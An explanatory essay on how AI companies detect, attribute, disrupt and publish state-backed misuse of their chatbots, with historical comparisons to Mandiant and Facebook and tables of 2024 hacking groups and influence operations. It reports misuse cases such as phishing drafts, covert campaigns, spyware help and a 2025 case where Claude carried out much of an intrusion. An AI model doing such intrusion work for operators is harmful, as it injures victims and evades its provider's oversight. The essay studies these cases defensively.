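# AI companies as investigators of state-backed misuse of their models

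## What AI companies do about state-backed misuse

State-backed misuse occurs when a government body, or someone working for one, uses an AI model in ways that break the rules of the company that runs it. People linked to governments have used chatbots to polish reports on the harassment of dissidents, write comments under false names and refine phishing emails. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, employ investigators who look for such users and close their accounts. The companies often also publish threat reports, which describe what they found and stopped.

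Intelligence and police agencies once did most investigations of state-backed operations, until computer-security firms and then social networks took on some of them. AI companies joined in 2024. Unlike social networks, which hold the finished posts, they hold an operation's drafts, translations and sometimes the operators' memos to their superiors.

### One case in six steps

AI companies handle state-backed misuse in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, share, and publish. An invented case shows how the steps connect. The interior ministry of a country called Velmark pays a small marketing firm to discredit an exiled newspaper editor, and four of the firm's employees open accounts with an American chatbot.

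Detection starts with a small signal, such as an automated filter flagging one account because its user asked for forty reader comments, each in a different voice, all accusing the same woman of theft. Tips can also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a likely Russian account used to produce articles on African politics. OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from Meta.

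A single request for forty voices proves little, since novelists and advertisers make such requests too. So the investigators read through the account's history and look for similar accounts. They find three more that share a phone number and reuse the same instructions, and one of these contains a spreadsheet of daily posting quotas. Then they search the web for sentences the model wrote. In a real case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. In the African case, the investigators looked up an author who, according to the articles, had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. They found no record of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database.

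Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an operation and for whom, made with a stated degree of confidence. The four users write in Velmark's language, keep Velmark's office hours and connect through VPNs, which disguise their location. The only evidence that points to more than a country is an invoice addressed to the ministry, which one of them uploads.

The company now disrupts the operation by closing the four accounts, which takes away one tool. It may also warn the editor. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI reported that about two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

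When a company shares its findings, it can hurt the operators more than by banning their accounts. The company tells the social network which accounts posted the operators' comments. It also shares indicators of compromise, such as web domains and file fingerprints, which let others check whether the same group attacked them. It may also report the operation to the authorities, as OpenAI said it had done with two cases in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

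Finally, the company publishes a threat report, which usually gives the operation a nickname. Publication lets outsiders check some of the company's claims. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose website carried copied articles under the wrong names. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Those researchers could confirm that the institute was a sham, but not that Russians had operated the accounts, because the evidence for that is in OpenAI's logs.

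### What the company sees, and what it misses

People listen to these companies because of their logs. The US government has many sources of intelligence but no access to AI firms' internal data, Max Lesser argued in *New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The companies hold the prompts, the email addresses and phone numbers behind the accounts and, for paying customers, billing details. A government can often obtain such records by legal order, but it has to know which account to ask about.

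Users also give chatbots information they would never post publicly. In one case that OpenAI judged likely Chinese, a user who wanted help installing face-swapping software uploaded a screenshot of the computer's hardware specifications. The people promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian, which is a very clear sign of intent.

The Takaichi case shows how much a company can learn from a single account. The user asked ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, these involved 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. One report gave a count of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which drew more than 300 shares or comments. All of these claims come from one official's reports to others, and people who write status reports have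 reasons to exaggerate their results, which makes the low engagement figure more believable. OpenAI therefore checked what it could against the open web. It found a rare hashtag from the reports on X and two other sites, and it also found traces of a fake obituary for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. The company wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims".

A company can see only how people use its own products. The writer on African politics asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that a group of Chinese-language users used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools that they meant to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Companies can sometimes combine what they find. OpenAI, for example, confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was the same one that Anthropic had flagged.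 Nobody can do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because no provider logs their use. The Chinese status reports mentioned two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

AI companies also can't see most of an operation's effects in the world. OpenAI could read the emails that a fake consultancy drafted to American officials and analysts, but could not tell whether anyone had sent them. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America under the name "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and only in a minority of cases to make campaign material. A company may therefore see an operation's internal reports but little of its other activity. For the same reason, the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much states are doing with AI,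 since it partly reflects which operators were careless enough to use a product that its owner was monitoring.

### How far an attribution goes

An attribution can identify a country, an organisation or a person. Language, working hours and VPN use are often enough to identify the country. The fake consultancy claimed to be in Hong Kong, but its staff wrote prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China and kept mainland business hours. Identifying an organisation takes more evidence. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI named Russia as the origin of the Latin American campaign but did not attribute it to any specific actor. It did point to evidence of a connection with a group known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. For an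 Iranian campaign in the same report, OpenAI named neither an organisation nor a person. It attributed the Takaichi account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", whom it did not name.

None of these levels is the same as state backing. OpenAI traced one network, which generated comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The Pakistani part was for hire, and the published case involves no government. Contractors also work for states, so an operator without an official post may still be working for a government. FDD read OpenAI's evidence on one Chinese operation as pointing to proxies rather than officers of the Ministry of State Security. "Originated in Russia" means that the users were in Russia. OpenAI made that claim in the Burke Institute case, but said it could not determine how the operators in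 Russia, the institute and a handful of apparent representatives in Israel were related.

OpenAI wrote that parts of the cult-leader network "very likely" came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that others "likely" came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. American intelligence analysts follow a directive, ICD 203, that defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. OpenAI's February 2026 report gives no probabilities for these terms, so readers can rank its claims by confidence but cannot tell how often a "likely" claim should turn out wrong.

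### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, has spread. Ben Nimmo defined the scale's six categories in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. He was then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika, and CyberScoop now describes him as principal investigator at OpenAI.

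| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news outlets |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

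OpenAI put the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category 3. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, the first operation the company had disrupted at that level.

An operation's category depends on which boundary it crossed, not on how many people it reached. The cult-leader network got a low Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles, although its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and its typical posts drew single-digit engagement. The Rybar operation stayed in Category 3 even though the network's main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers and one tweet passed 150,000 views.

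The Breakout Scale also does not measure persuasion. Nimmo designed it so that analysts could rate an operation from observable data without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, takes the stricter view that only behavioural change counts, and only when compared with an estimate of what would have happened anyway. That standard is right in principle, but investigators almost never have the evidence to apply it in the week of a takedown.

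*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a more practical criticism, that the scale suits operations that seek virality but is less suited to others. Harassment is one example. The Chinese status reports described sending terrorist images to the holder of one pro-Taiwan account. Such an operation is aimed at a single person, and it could silence that person completely and still be rated Category 1.

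### By what right, and answerable to whom

Legitimacy is the right to exercise a power. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes having that right from being widely believed to have it. The paper concerns bodies like the World Trade Organization. An AI company governs much less than they do, but it also makes rules for people in many countries and penalizes those who break them. Its claim to legitimacy could rest on a mandate, fair procedure or good results.

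AI companies have little mandate to investigate state-backed misuse and publish their findings. Users who accept the terms of service agree that a company may close their accounts, but hardly that it may publicly link those accounts to a ministry. People who appear in a threat report but never opened an account have agreed to nothing. A government could authorise the work, but Buchanan and Keohane deny that state consent is enough. They argue that a state that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and that even in a democracy the chain from voter to official can grow so long that popular control is nominal.

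Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's integrity by whether its conduct matches the rules and goals it proclaims. They also want it to justify consequential decisions publicly, in a form that critics can answer in time. AI companies have their strongest case on results, where the test is whether an institution provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. If only the company can see the prompts, it may well pass. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. The same caution ought to apply to rights, since possessing the logs does not by itself make a company the proper accuser. Buchanan and Keohane's minimum requirement is that an institution not persist in violating basic human rights, and above that minimum, legitimacy comes in degrees.

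*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold a power-wielder to a set of standards, judge whether it has met them and impose sanctions if it has not. This requires standards, information and sanctions, where a sanction is any harm to the power-wielder, such as a fine or a lost customer. The actors may be the people who entrusted the power or the people it affects. Firms fit the first model badly, because nobody delegated their global power to them and shareholders seldom object to conduct that profits the firm at outsiders' expense. Courts and regulators can act against firms at home, but accountability abroad depends mostly on the market and reputation.

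Reputation keeps an accuser accountable only when outsiders can check its claims. Grant and Keohane recall that in 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink an oil installation, the Brent Spar, with 5,000 tons of oil aboard. Greenpeace had to admit that the figure was far too high, and an independent certification body, which had a physical object to inspect, broadly confirmed Shell's own estimate. When an AI company accuses Velmark's ministry, the evidence is in private logs, and the company decides which parts to publish. It has decent reasons for withholding some of them, including other users' privacy and the risk of teaching operators how to hide. Buchanan and Keohane would still presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently refused to give outsiders the information they need.

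"Quasi-sovereign" is a label for a private firm that performs functions usually reserved to states without a state's legal powers or duties. The label is easy to overuse, because AI companies have almost no political authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them by coercion. An AI company can exclude a user, expose an operation and inform those who might act, but it cannot arrest anyone, subpoena another firm's records or freeze a ministry's assets. In 2023 the US Department of Justice brought charges against Chinese police officers over the online harassment of dissidents; when OpenAI found similar conduct in its own logs, it closed an account. The lack of a state's legal duties matters as much as the lack of its powers. A prosecutor has to show the defence the evidence, but if the company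 in the Velmark case has named the wrong marketing firm, it does not have to open its logs unless that firm goes to court and a judge orders it to.

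## Before 2024: security firms and social networks name state operations

Private firms had been accusing states of hacking and covert propaganda for over a decade before AI companies joined them. Security firms used the traces that intruders left on customers' networks, and social networks used records of the accounts they hosted.

### Google and Mandiant accuse China

In January 2010, Google announced that intruders had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attack originated in China and also hit at least twenty other large companies. One of its main goals was apparently to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders seem to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines but not the text of any emails.

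In its post about the attack, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing its offices in China. It did not write that the Chinese government was behind the attack, but few readers can have doubted that it blamed the government. The next day, Villeneuve (2010) called the government's responsibility unclear in *Google's New Approach*, a comment for the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists.

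Mandiant, an American firm that companies hired to investigate break-ins, went much further in February 2013. Three years earlier it had written that there was "no way to determine" how far the Chinese government was involved. Now Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) attributed seven years of espionage against 141 organisations to one office of China's military, Unit 61398. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that keeps coming back to its victims.)

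Mandiant first traced the intruders to Shanghai. Over two years it had watched them log into their attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97 per cent of those sessions the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Nearly all the connections came from Chinese internet addresses. It linked the intruders to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served Pudong, the district where Unit 61398 was based.

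Mandiant then compared the group with Unit 61398. The unit trained its staff in network operations and required them to know English, and 87 per cent of the group's victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. China Telecom had provided special fibre-optic lines for the unit in the name of national defence. Mandiant also described three of the group's operators by their online names. One of them, "SuperHard", had given his location as Pudong. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise with the report.

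Outsiders found the place easier to accept than the unit. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, agreed that the intrusions came from Pudong and doubted that such an operation could run without at least tacit government approval, but was not yet convinced about Unit 61398. Mandiant conceded "one other unlikely possibility", namely that some other secret organisation was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. China called the report "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*

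In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking American companies. Prosecutors identified one of them as "UglyGorilla", another of the three names Mandiant had given. This is good evidence for Mandiant's conclusion, since prosecutors could draw on sources that Mandiant could not. But no court has tested the evidence, because the five stayed in China.

It is less clear whether the exposure changed what China did. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, cites American government sources who said that the Chinese military cut back its economic espionage after the indictment. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack each other's companies. Reported thefts fell after 2014, but *Attribution by Indictment* treats the cause as unclear. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged hackers linked to the Ministry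 of State Security over thefts that had begun in 2014, so the work may have moved from the military to the ministry.

### Facebook removes covert networks

Social networks began making public accusations after the 2016 American election. In September 2017 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, announced that the company had found about 470 fake accounts and pages that had probably operated from Russia. They had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 advertisements. Facebook later tied the accounts and pages to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that Yevgeny Prigozhin financed.

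From 2018 on, Facebook regularly announced such removals. Its rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" let it remove a network for hiding who ran it, whatever the posts said. As a result, Facebook did not have to judge whether each political claim was true, and its case against a network rested largely on login records and other data that only Facebook held.

Facebook sometimes removed a network without naming a culprit. In July 2018 it took down 32 pages and accounts but said it lacked the technical evidence to identify who was behind them. Stamos explained that the company could compare technical traces and working methods, but was poorly placed to judge whether a network's apparent motives matched a government's goals. Outsiders could still study the posts, which had been public. Facebook had let researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examine some of the pages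 before it removed them.

Security firms and social networks soon began to work together. In August 2018 Facebook acted on a tip from FireEye, the security firm that had bought Mandiant, and removed 652 pages, groups and accounts that it traced to Iran. Staff also moved between these companies. Nimmo worked at Graphika before joining Facebook in 2021, and later went to OpenAI.

### Speed and freedom from diplomacy

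Governments often know who attacked them and keep quiet. In 2015 the US government's personnel agency disclosed the theft of records on more than 21 million people. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed the theft to China, but the closest thing to an official accusation was a remark by the director of national intelligence, James Clapper: "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Eichensehr's explanation is that a government that accuses another comes under pressure to follow up with charges or sanctions, which a company doesn't face.

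American officials have found it convenient for security firms to name state operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risky Business* says that Ash Carter, as defence secretary, praised security firms in 2015 for exposing hackers. It adds that when companies make the accusations, the government avoids the diplomatic repercussions of making them itself. Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, points out that diplomats can cite a company's findings in talks without seeming aggressive. Companies can also combine data from many sources without classification limits, so they can warn potential victims sooner.

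In the fullest study of these benefits and risks, *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (2021), Romanosky and Boudreaux interviewed fifteen senior experts to find out whether private attribution serves the US government's interests. They concluded that it mostly adds to what the government can do alone. They saw room for more cooperation, partly through former colleagues now split between government and industry, but warned that a relationship that was too close or too structured could backfire. They also saw a risk that victims, journalists and foreign governments would turn to the companies first and sideline the government. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how often each benefit or risk occurs, and the study focused on the interests of the US government, which may differ from those of the victims or the accused.

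James Trainor, a former head of the FBI's cyber division, said that security firms' reports caused trouble for government investigations at least "every few months", according to CyberScoop's *Security firms sometimes wreck FBI investigations. Here's how*. Neither Trainor nor the other officials would name a case, so the claim is hard to assess. Romanosky worries that a premature accusation could force a government to react in public and upset a negotiation. In September 2015, a report by the firm ThreatConnect on a Chinese hacking group made the front page of the Wall Street Journal on the day President Obama met Xi Jinping. ThreatConnect had briefed US agencies beforehand, but it made the decision to publish itself.

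Companies can also contradict the government. After hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, credible firms disputed the official attribution to North Korea, and the Council on Foreign Relations described weeks of uncertainty that undermined efforts to hold the country accountable. That was a real harm if the government was right. But independent checking will sometimes produce disagreement, and a government that wants companies to confirm its accusations has to accept that.

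Kris (2026) makes a more basic complaint in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, which is that companies are now routinely the first to find and attribute cyberthreats but "don't answer to the voters". Secrecy makes intelligence agencies less accountable too, though voters can at least replace the politicians in charge of them.

### Whose attackers get reported

Commercial firms choose which attacks to investigate and which findings to publish. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined the results of those choices using the available public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13 per cent) discussed a threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and 22 (4 per cent) made it their main subject. Eight of the commercial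 reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which private vendors sell to governments, although by 2018 the Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 51 countries.

These figures would mean little if hackers seldom attacked civil society, so the researchers examined APT28, a group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. The security firm SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign in 2016 and found that 36 per cent belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority.

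The commercial reports also focused on a few states. They attributed 40 operations against civil society to a state, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six operations to those three countries and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that market incentives lead security firms to neglect attacks on activists. In their account, a public report mostly advertises a firm's paid services, and the firm shows its skill best by reporting a dramatic attack on the kind of victim that might become a customer. They quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the Moscow security firm Kaspersky, who wrote that the purpose of such reports was a "PR-coup". Activists can rarely pay for protection, so reporting attacks on them brings in little business.

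A more mundane explanation is that security firms see most clearly what happens on their customers' machines. This would produce much of the same pattern even in a firm that did not use its reports for marketing. The study's counts cannot separate the two causes, and the study acknowledges that they cannot prove why firms wrote the reports. It also grants that the independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. Ronald Deibert, one of its three authors, directs the Citizen Lab, the best known of those centres. The gap remains, but these limits mean that nobody knows what share of reports would be proportionate.

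Lenny Zeltser, who works in the security industry, told Cybersecurity Dive that if society finds the coverage insufficient, it should look to taxpayer-funded organisations for the rest. That is a fair reply to the charge that the firms are neglecting a duty, but it doesn't help the scholars and officials who rely on the reports to learn what states do, often because they have no other source.

### National loyalty

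A firm's home country also influences whom it names. Romanosky and Boudreaux note that American threat-intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to the US government, although a public tracker they cite lists 22 incidents with at least some American sponsorship.

CyberScoop's *In the opaque world of government hacking, private firms grapple with allegiances* reported that several firms had been reluctant to expose hacking by the United States and its allies. FireEye would not expose certain activities by "friendlies", such as an American-linked operation to spy on suspected terrorists. The founder of the Dutch firm Fox-IT said it had kept quiet about the Regin malware because publication might interfere with American and British intelligence operations. A former CrowdStrike employee said the company had no explicit rule, but staff sensed that being first to write about American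 or allied hacking was "not an advantageous thing to do".

Kaspersky filled part of the gap. In 2015 it documented the "Equation Group", now widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency, though it did not name the United States. A later Kaspersky report exposed a campaign called Slingshot, which turned out to be an American military operation against al-Qaeda and ISIS. Slingshot shows why firms hesitate, since they often publish before they know whose operation they have found or what it is for. But a firm that makes exceptions for friendly governments should at least announce them. Robert Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, told CyberScoop that a firm needs a public and consistent policy. Dragos names no governments because it believes that customers gain nothing from it and that a mistake could raise tensions between states.

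Firms sometimes name operations linked to their own country. In November 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) reported that it had removed a covert network linked to people associated with the US military. Meta's case differed from FireEye's because the operators had broken Meta's rules and other researchers had already published an analysis of the campaign.

In *The Ethics and Perils of APT Research* (2015), Guerrero-Saade argued that researchers who once analysed viruses for a friendly community of colleagues had become intelligence brokers and had not come to terms with the change. Their findings now mattered to governments, but the researchers lacked the protection that a state gives its own intelligence officers. Mandiant had expected reprisals from China when it published its APT1 report, and within days hackers were emailing infected copies of it.

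Some technology companies would prefer to stay out of these conflicts. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on the industry to become a "digital Switzerland". According to *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr, 2019), the idea implies both that companies are governments' equals rather than their subordinates and that they are neutral. Equal status makes companies potential rivals of states, able to resist a government on their users' behalf. But a company intent on neutrality may let a government's attack on its users go unchallenged. A security firm that exposes Chinese hackers but not American ones is not neutral and shows little independence from its own government.

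### Evidence that others can check

A firm can be biased in what it publishes and still make accurate accusations, so readers need a way to check each one. Eichensehr proposes that anyone who publicly accuses a state of a cyberattack should provide enough evidence for others to crosscheck or corroborate the claim. She wants international law to require this of governments and urges companies to follow the same standard voluntarily, as many already do. The evidence can take any form, as long as outsiders with their own data could use it to confirm or debunk the accusation. This makes the accuser's reputation matter less.

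The APT1 report came close to meeting that standard. Other firms could search for Mandiant's indicators in their own records, and anyone could look up who had registered the internet addresses. The final link to Unit 61398 was harder to check, as the Internet Governance Project's doubts suggest.

Attackers can read published evidence and adapt to it. Mandiant predicted that Unit 61398 would change its techniques. Blake Darche, of the security firm Area 1, told CyberScoop that the group "disappeared entirely" after the report. Several rival firms had been following the same hackers and lost track of them. Jake Williams, of the firm Rendition InfoSec, called this a "pawn sacrifice", in which Mandiant gave up indicators that much of the industry already knew and was then better placed than its competitors to find the new ones. A standard that rewards disclosure can therefore also give an advantage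 to the firm that publishes first.

Others have proposed a central body to judge the evidence. In 2016 Microsoft suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with experts from governments, companies and universities. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, later proposed a consortium that would exclude governments. Eichensehr would keep a variety of accusers alongside any such body. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* argues that private attributions are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and sometimes fill gaps that governments leave. Variety works as a check only if the accusers have different data and loyalties, as Kaspersky and FireEye did. If they do, the case for private attribution is strong when an accusation comes with checkable evidence, but much weaker when people add up the published accusations to work out who attacks whom.

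### When the accuser supplied the tool

An AI company differs from all these accusers because the operation used its product. Mandiant worked for the victims, who paid it and let it into their networks. An AI company investigates its own users and may never have dealt with the victims. Facebook's position was closer to an AI company's, since it sold the Internet Research Agency advertising and carried its posts, but the agency's staff had to write those posts themselves, whereas a chatbot can write them. An AI company's threat report therefore also describes how its own product behaved. Publishing it helps the company by showing that it caught the users, but may hurt it by showing how much the model helped them.

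An AI company can also read what the operators asked its model to do, whereas Mandiant had to infer Unit 61398's task from training requirements, keyboard settings and a list of victims. Because it sees these requests, an AI company can discover a plot against an activist as easily as one against a bank, provided the plotters use its model. A security firm tends to miss victims who cannot pay.

Crosschecking becomes harder, though, because other firms cannot compare notes on private prompts as they could on Mandiant's hackers.

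## 2024: the first bans of state-linked AI accounts

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut out five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Bob Rotsted, who led OpenAI's work on hacking threats, told Reuters that this was one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers used its technology (Carrier Management, 2024). By October OpenAI had published two longer reports, mostly on influence operations. It concluded each time that state-linked users used its models for fairly ordinary work and gained little from it.

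### Five hacking groups

Microsoft supplied the leads for these bans. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its security staff tracked more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the staff collected data on activity from online infrastructure they already associated with the groups, then passed it to OpenAI. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it closed the accounts it identified. The investigation therefore started from known hackers and led to their prompts, unlike the invented Velmark case, which started from a suspicious prompt.

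| Group (Microsoft's name) | State link, according to Microsoft | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia: Unit 26165 of the GRU, the military intelligence agency | Reading up on satellite communications and radar; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting likely phishing messages; understanding published software flaws |
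| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran: connected to the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, one of them meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website; coding help; ways to evade detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China: "state-affiliated" | Researching companies and security tools; debugging; likely phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China: "state-affiliated" | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing code |

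Neither company had seen a significant attack that used the models, or a particularly novel technique. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, then its leading model, offered hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with publicly available non-AI tools. Earlier tests with outside security experts had suggested the same. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice-president for customer security, told Reuters that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user".

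The finding of limited help is believable, since a search engine could have answered many of the requests in the table. But the companies did not measure uplift, which would have required knowing what the groups achieved with the models and what they would have achieved without them. They also refused to say how many accounts they had closed or how heavily the hackers had used them. In later cases the models gave more help, above all in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude carried out much of the intrusion work itself.

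Microsoft also announced a blanket ban on state-backed hackers using its AI products. Burt said the ban applied whether or not they had broken the law or the terms of service, though it did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Under such a rule, a user who only asks about radar can lose access because of who they are. If the company has misidentified the user, it has no other grounds for the ban, whereas Facebook could justify removing a covert network by citing its deception, even if it was unsure who ran it.

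### Influence operations with small audiences

In May, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had disrupted five such operations in three months. Ben Nimmo described them in an accompanying report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). In October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) put the year's total at more than 20 operations and deceptive networks. It described eleven of them, including three hacking groups. The table shows the reach of the other eight and of the five from May on the Breakout Scale.

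| Operation | Origin | Category | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (May) | Russia | 1 | Very few of its Telegram comments drew likes or replies |
| Doppelganger (May) | Russia | 2 | Typical posts on the site 9GAG got 5–10 upvotes and 15–200 downvotes |
| Spamouflage (May) | China | 2 | Some posts had apparently been viewed only by OpenAI's investigators |
| International Union of Virtual Media (May) | Iran | 2 | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three social networks |
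| Zero Zeno (May) | Israel | 2 | One of its YouTube channels had a single video with no views |
| Fake "Russian troll" (October) | Probably the US | Upper 3 | Thousands of retweets of posts about it |
| Stop News (October) | Russia | 3 | "Information partnerships" with a Yorkshire church and a Welsh school, among others |
| A2Z (October) | US | Upper 2 | The largest following on X was 222 |
| Storm-2035 (October) | Iran | Lower 2 | Most posts got few or no likes, shares or comments |
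| Bet Bot (October) | Not stated | 2 | Gambling spam; a few real people apparently replied to private messages |
| Rwandan election posts (October) | Rwanda | Possibly 2 | Thousands of tweets; some of its hashtags trended, but others used them too |
| Corrupt Comment (October) | Not stated | 1 | Most of its accounts had no followers |
| Tort Report (October) | Not stated | 1 | The Vietnamese posts it targeted for complaints stayed online |

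The operators asked ChatGPT for mundane help, such as translating text, writing short comments, fixing code and changing double quotation marks to single ones. None of the five operations in the May report relied on AI alone, and several mixed AI output with old memes or clumsy English they wrote themselves. The Russians behind Bad Grammar posted messages in which the model refused their requests. Nimmo told NPR that operators who can generate content but can't distribute it credibly will struggle (Bond, *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*).

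The deception that spread furthest was a hoax about AI. In June an account on X posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of ChatGPT credits. OpenAI found that the message could not have come from its models, although someone had used them to write the account's earlier, argumentative posts. The original post got five reposts, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, evidently because people enjoyed the idea of an inept Russian propagandist.

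The A2Z operation suggests that AI helped the operators in ways that reach does not measure. A2Z used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts and write replies in eleven languages, often praising Azerbaijan's government. OpenAI found about 150 of its accounts, suspected there were more, and wrote that an operation of this size would previously have needed a large team. The models apparently replaced many of the staff, though they did not win A2Z an audience. After OpenAI cut off access in early June, the accounts it had identified stopped posting until late August, when some resumed. A few of their new posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

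The October report also covered hacking. CyberAv3ngers, a group reportedly affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices. Public reports had tied the group to attacks on water systems in Pennsylvania and Ireland. SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected was based in China, used ChatGPT to research software flaws while sending emails containing malware to OpenAI employees. An Iranian group called Storm-0817 sought help with Android spyware and with a tool for collecting Instagram data. The group seems to have tested the Instagram tool on a journalist critical of the Iranian government.

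OpenAI again judged the help from its models limited and incremental. But its view of Storm-0817's activity was valuable because the spyware was still unfinished, so OpenAI could publish the domain of the server meant to control infected phones before the system was fully operational.

### Why publishing looked cheap

In 2024 these reports could reasonably be seen as a public service with few drawbacks. The companies exposed translators, copywriters and novice programmers, most of whom worked for groups researchers already knew. OpenAI said that sharing its findings would help others prepare. Publication could also produce new knowledge. Microsoft had exposed some of Storm-2035's websites in August, and OpenAI used that report to find ChatGPT accounts whose users were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an earlier Iranian campaign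 aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly connected to the websites.

Publishing also did little harm to OpenAI's reputation, since the company could report that its product had barely helped the people misusing it. In *Generative influence*, Nover took the May report as a sign that OpenAI wanted to look responsible. Reporting that the effects were small was still useful to the public, which might otherwise have thought trolls were everywhere.

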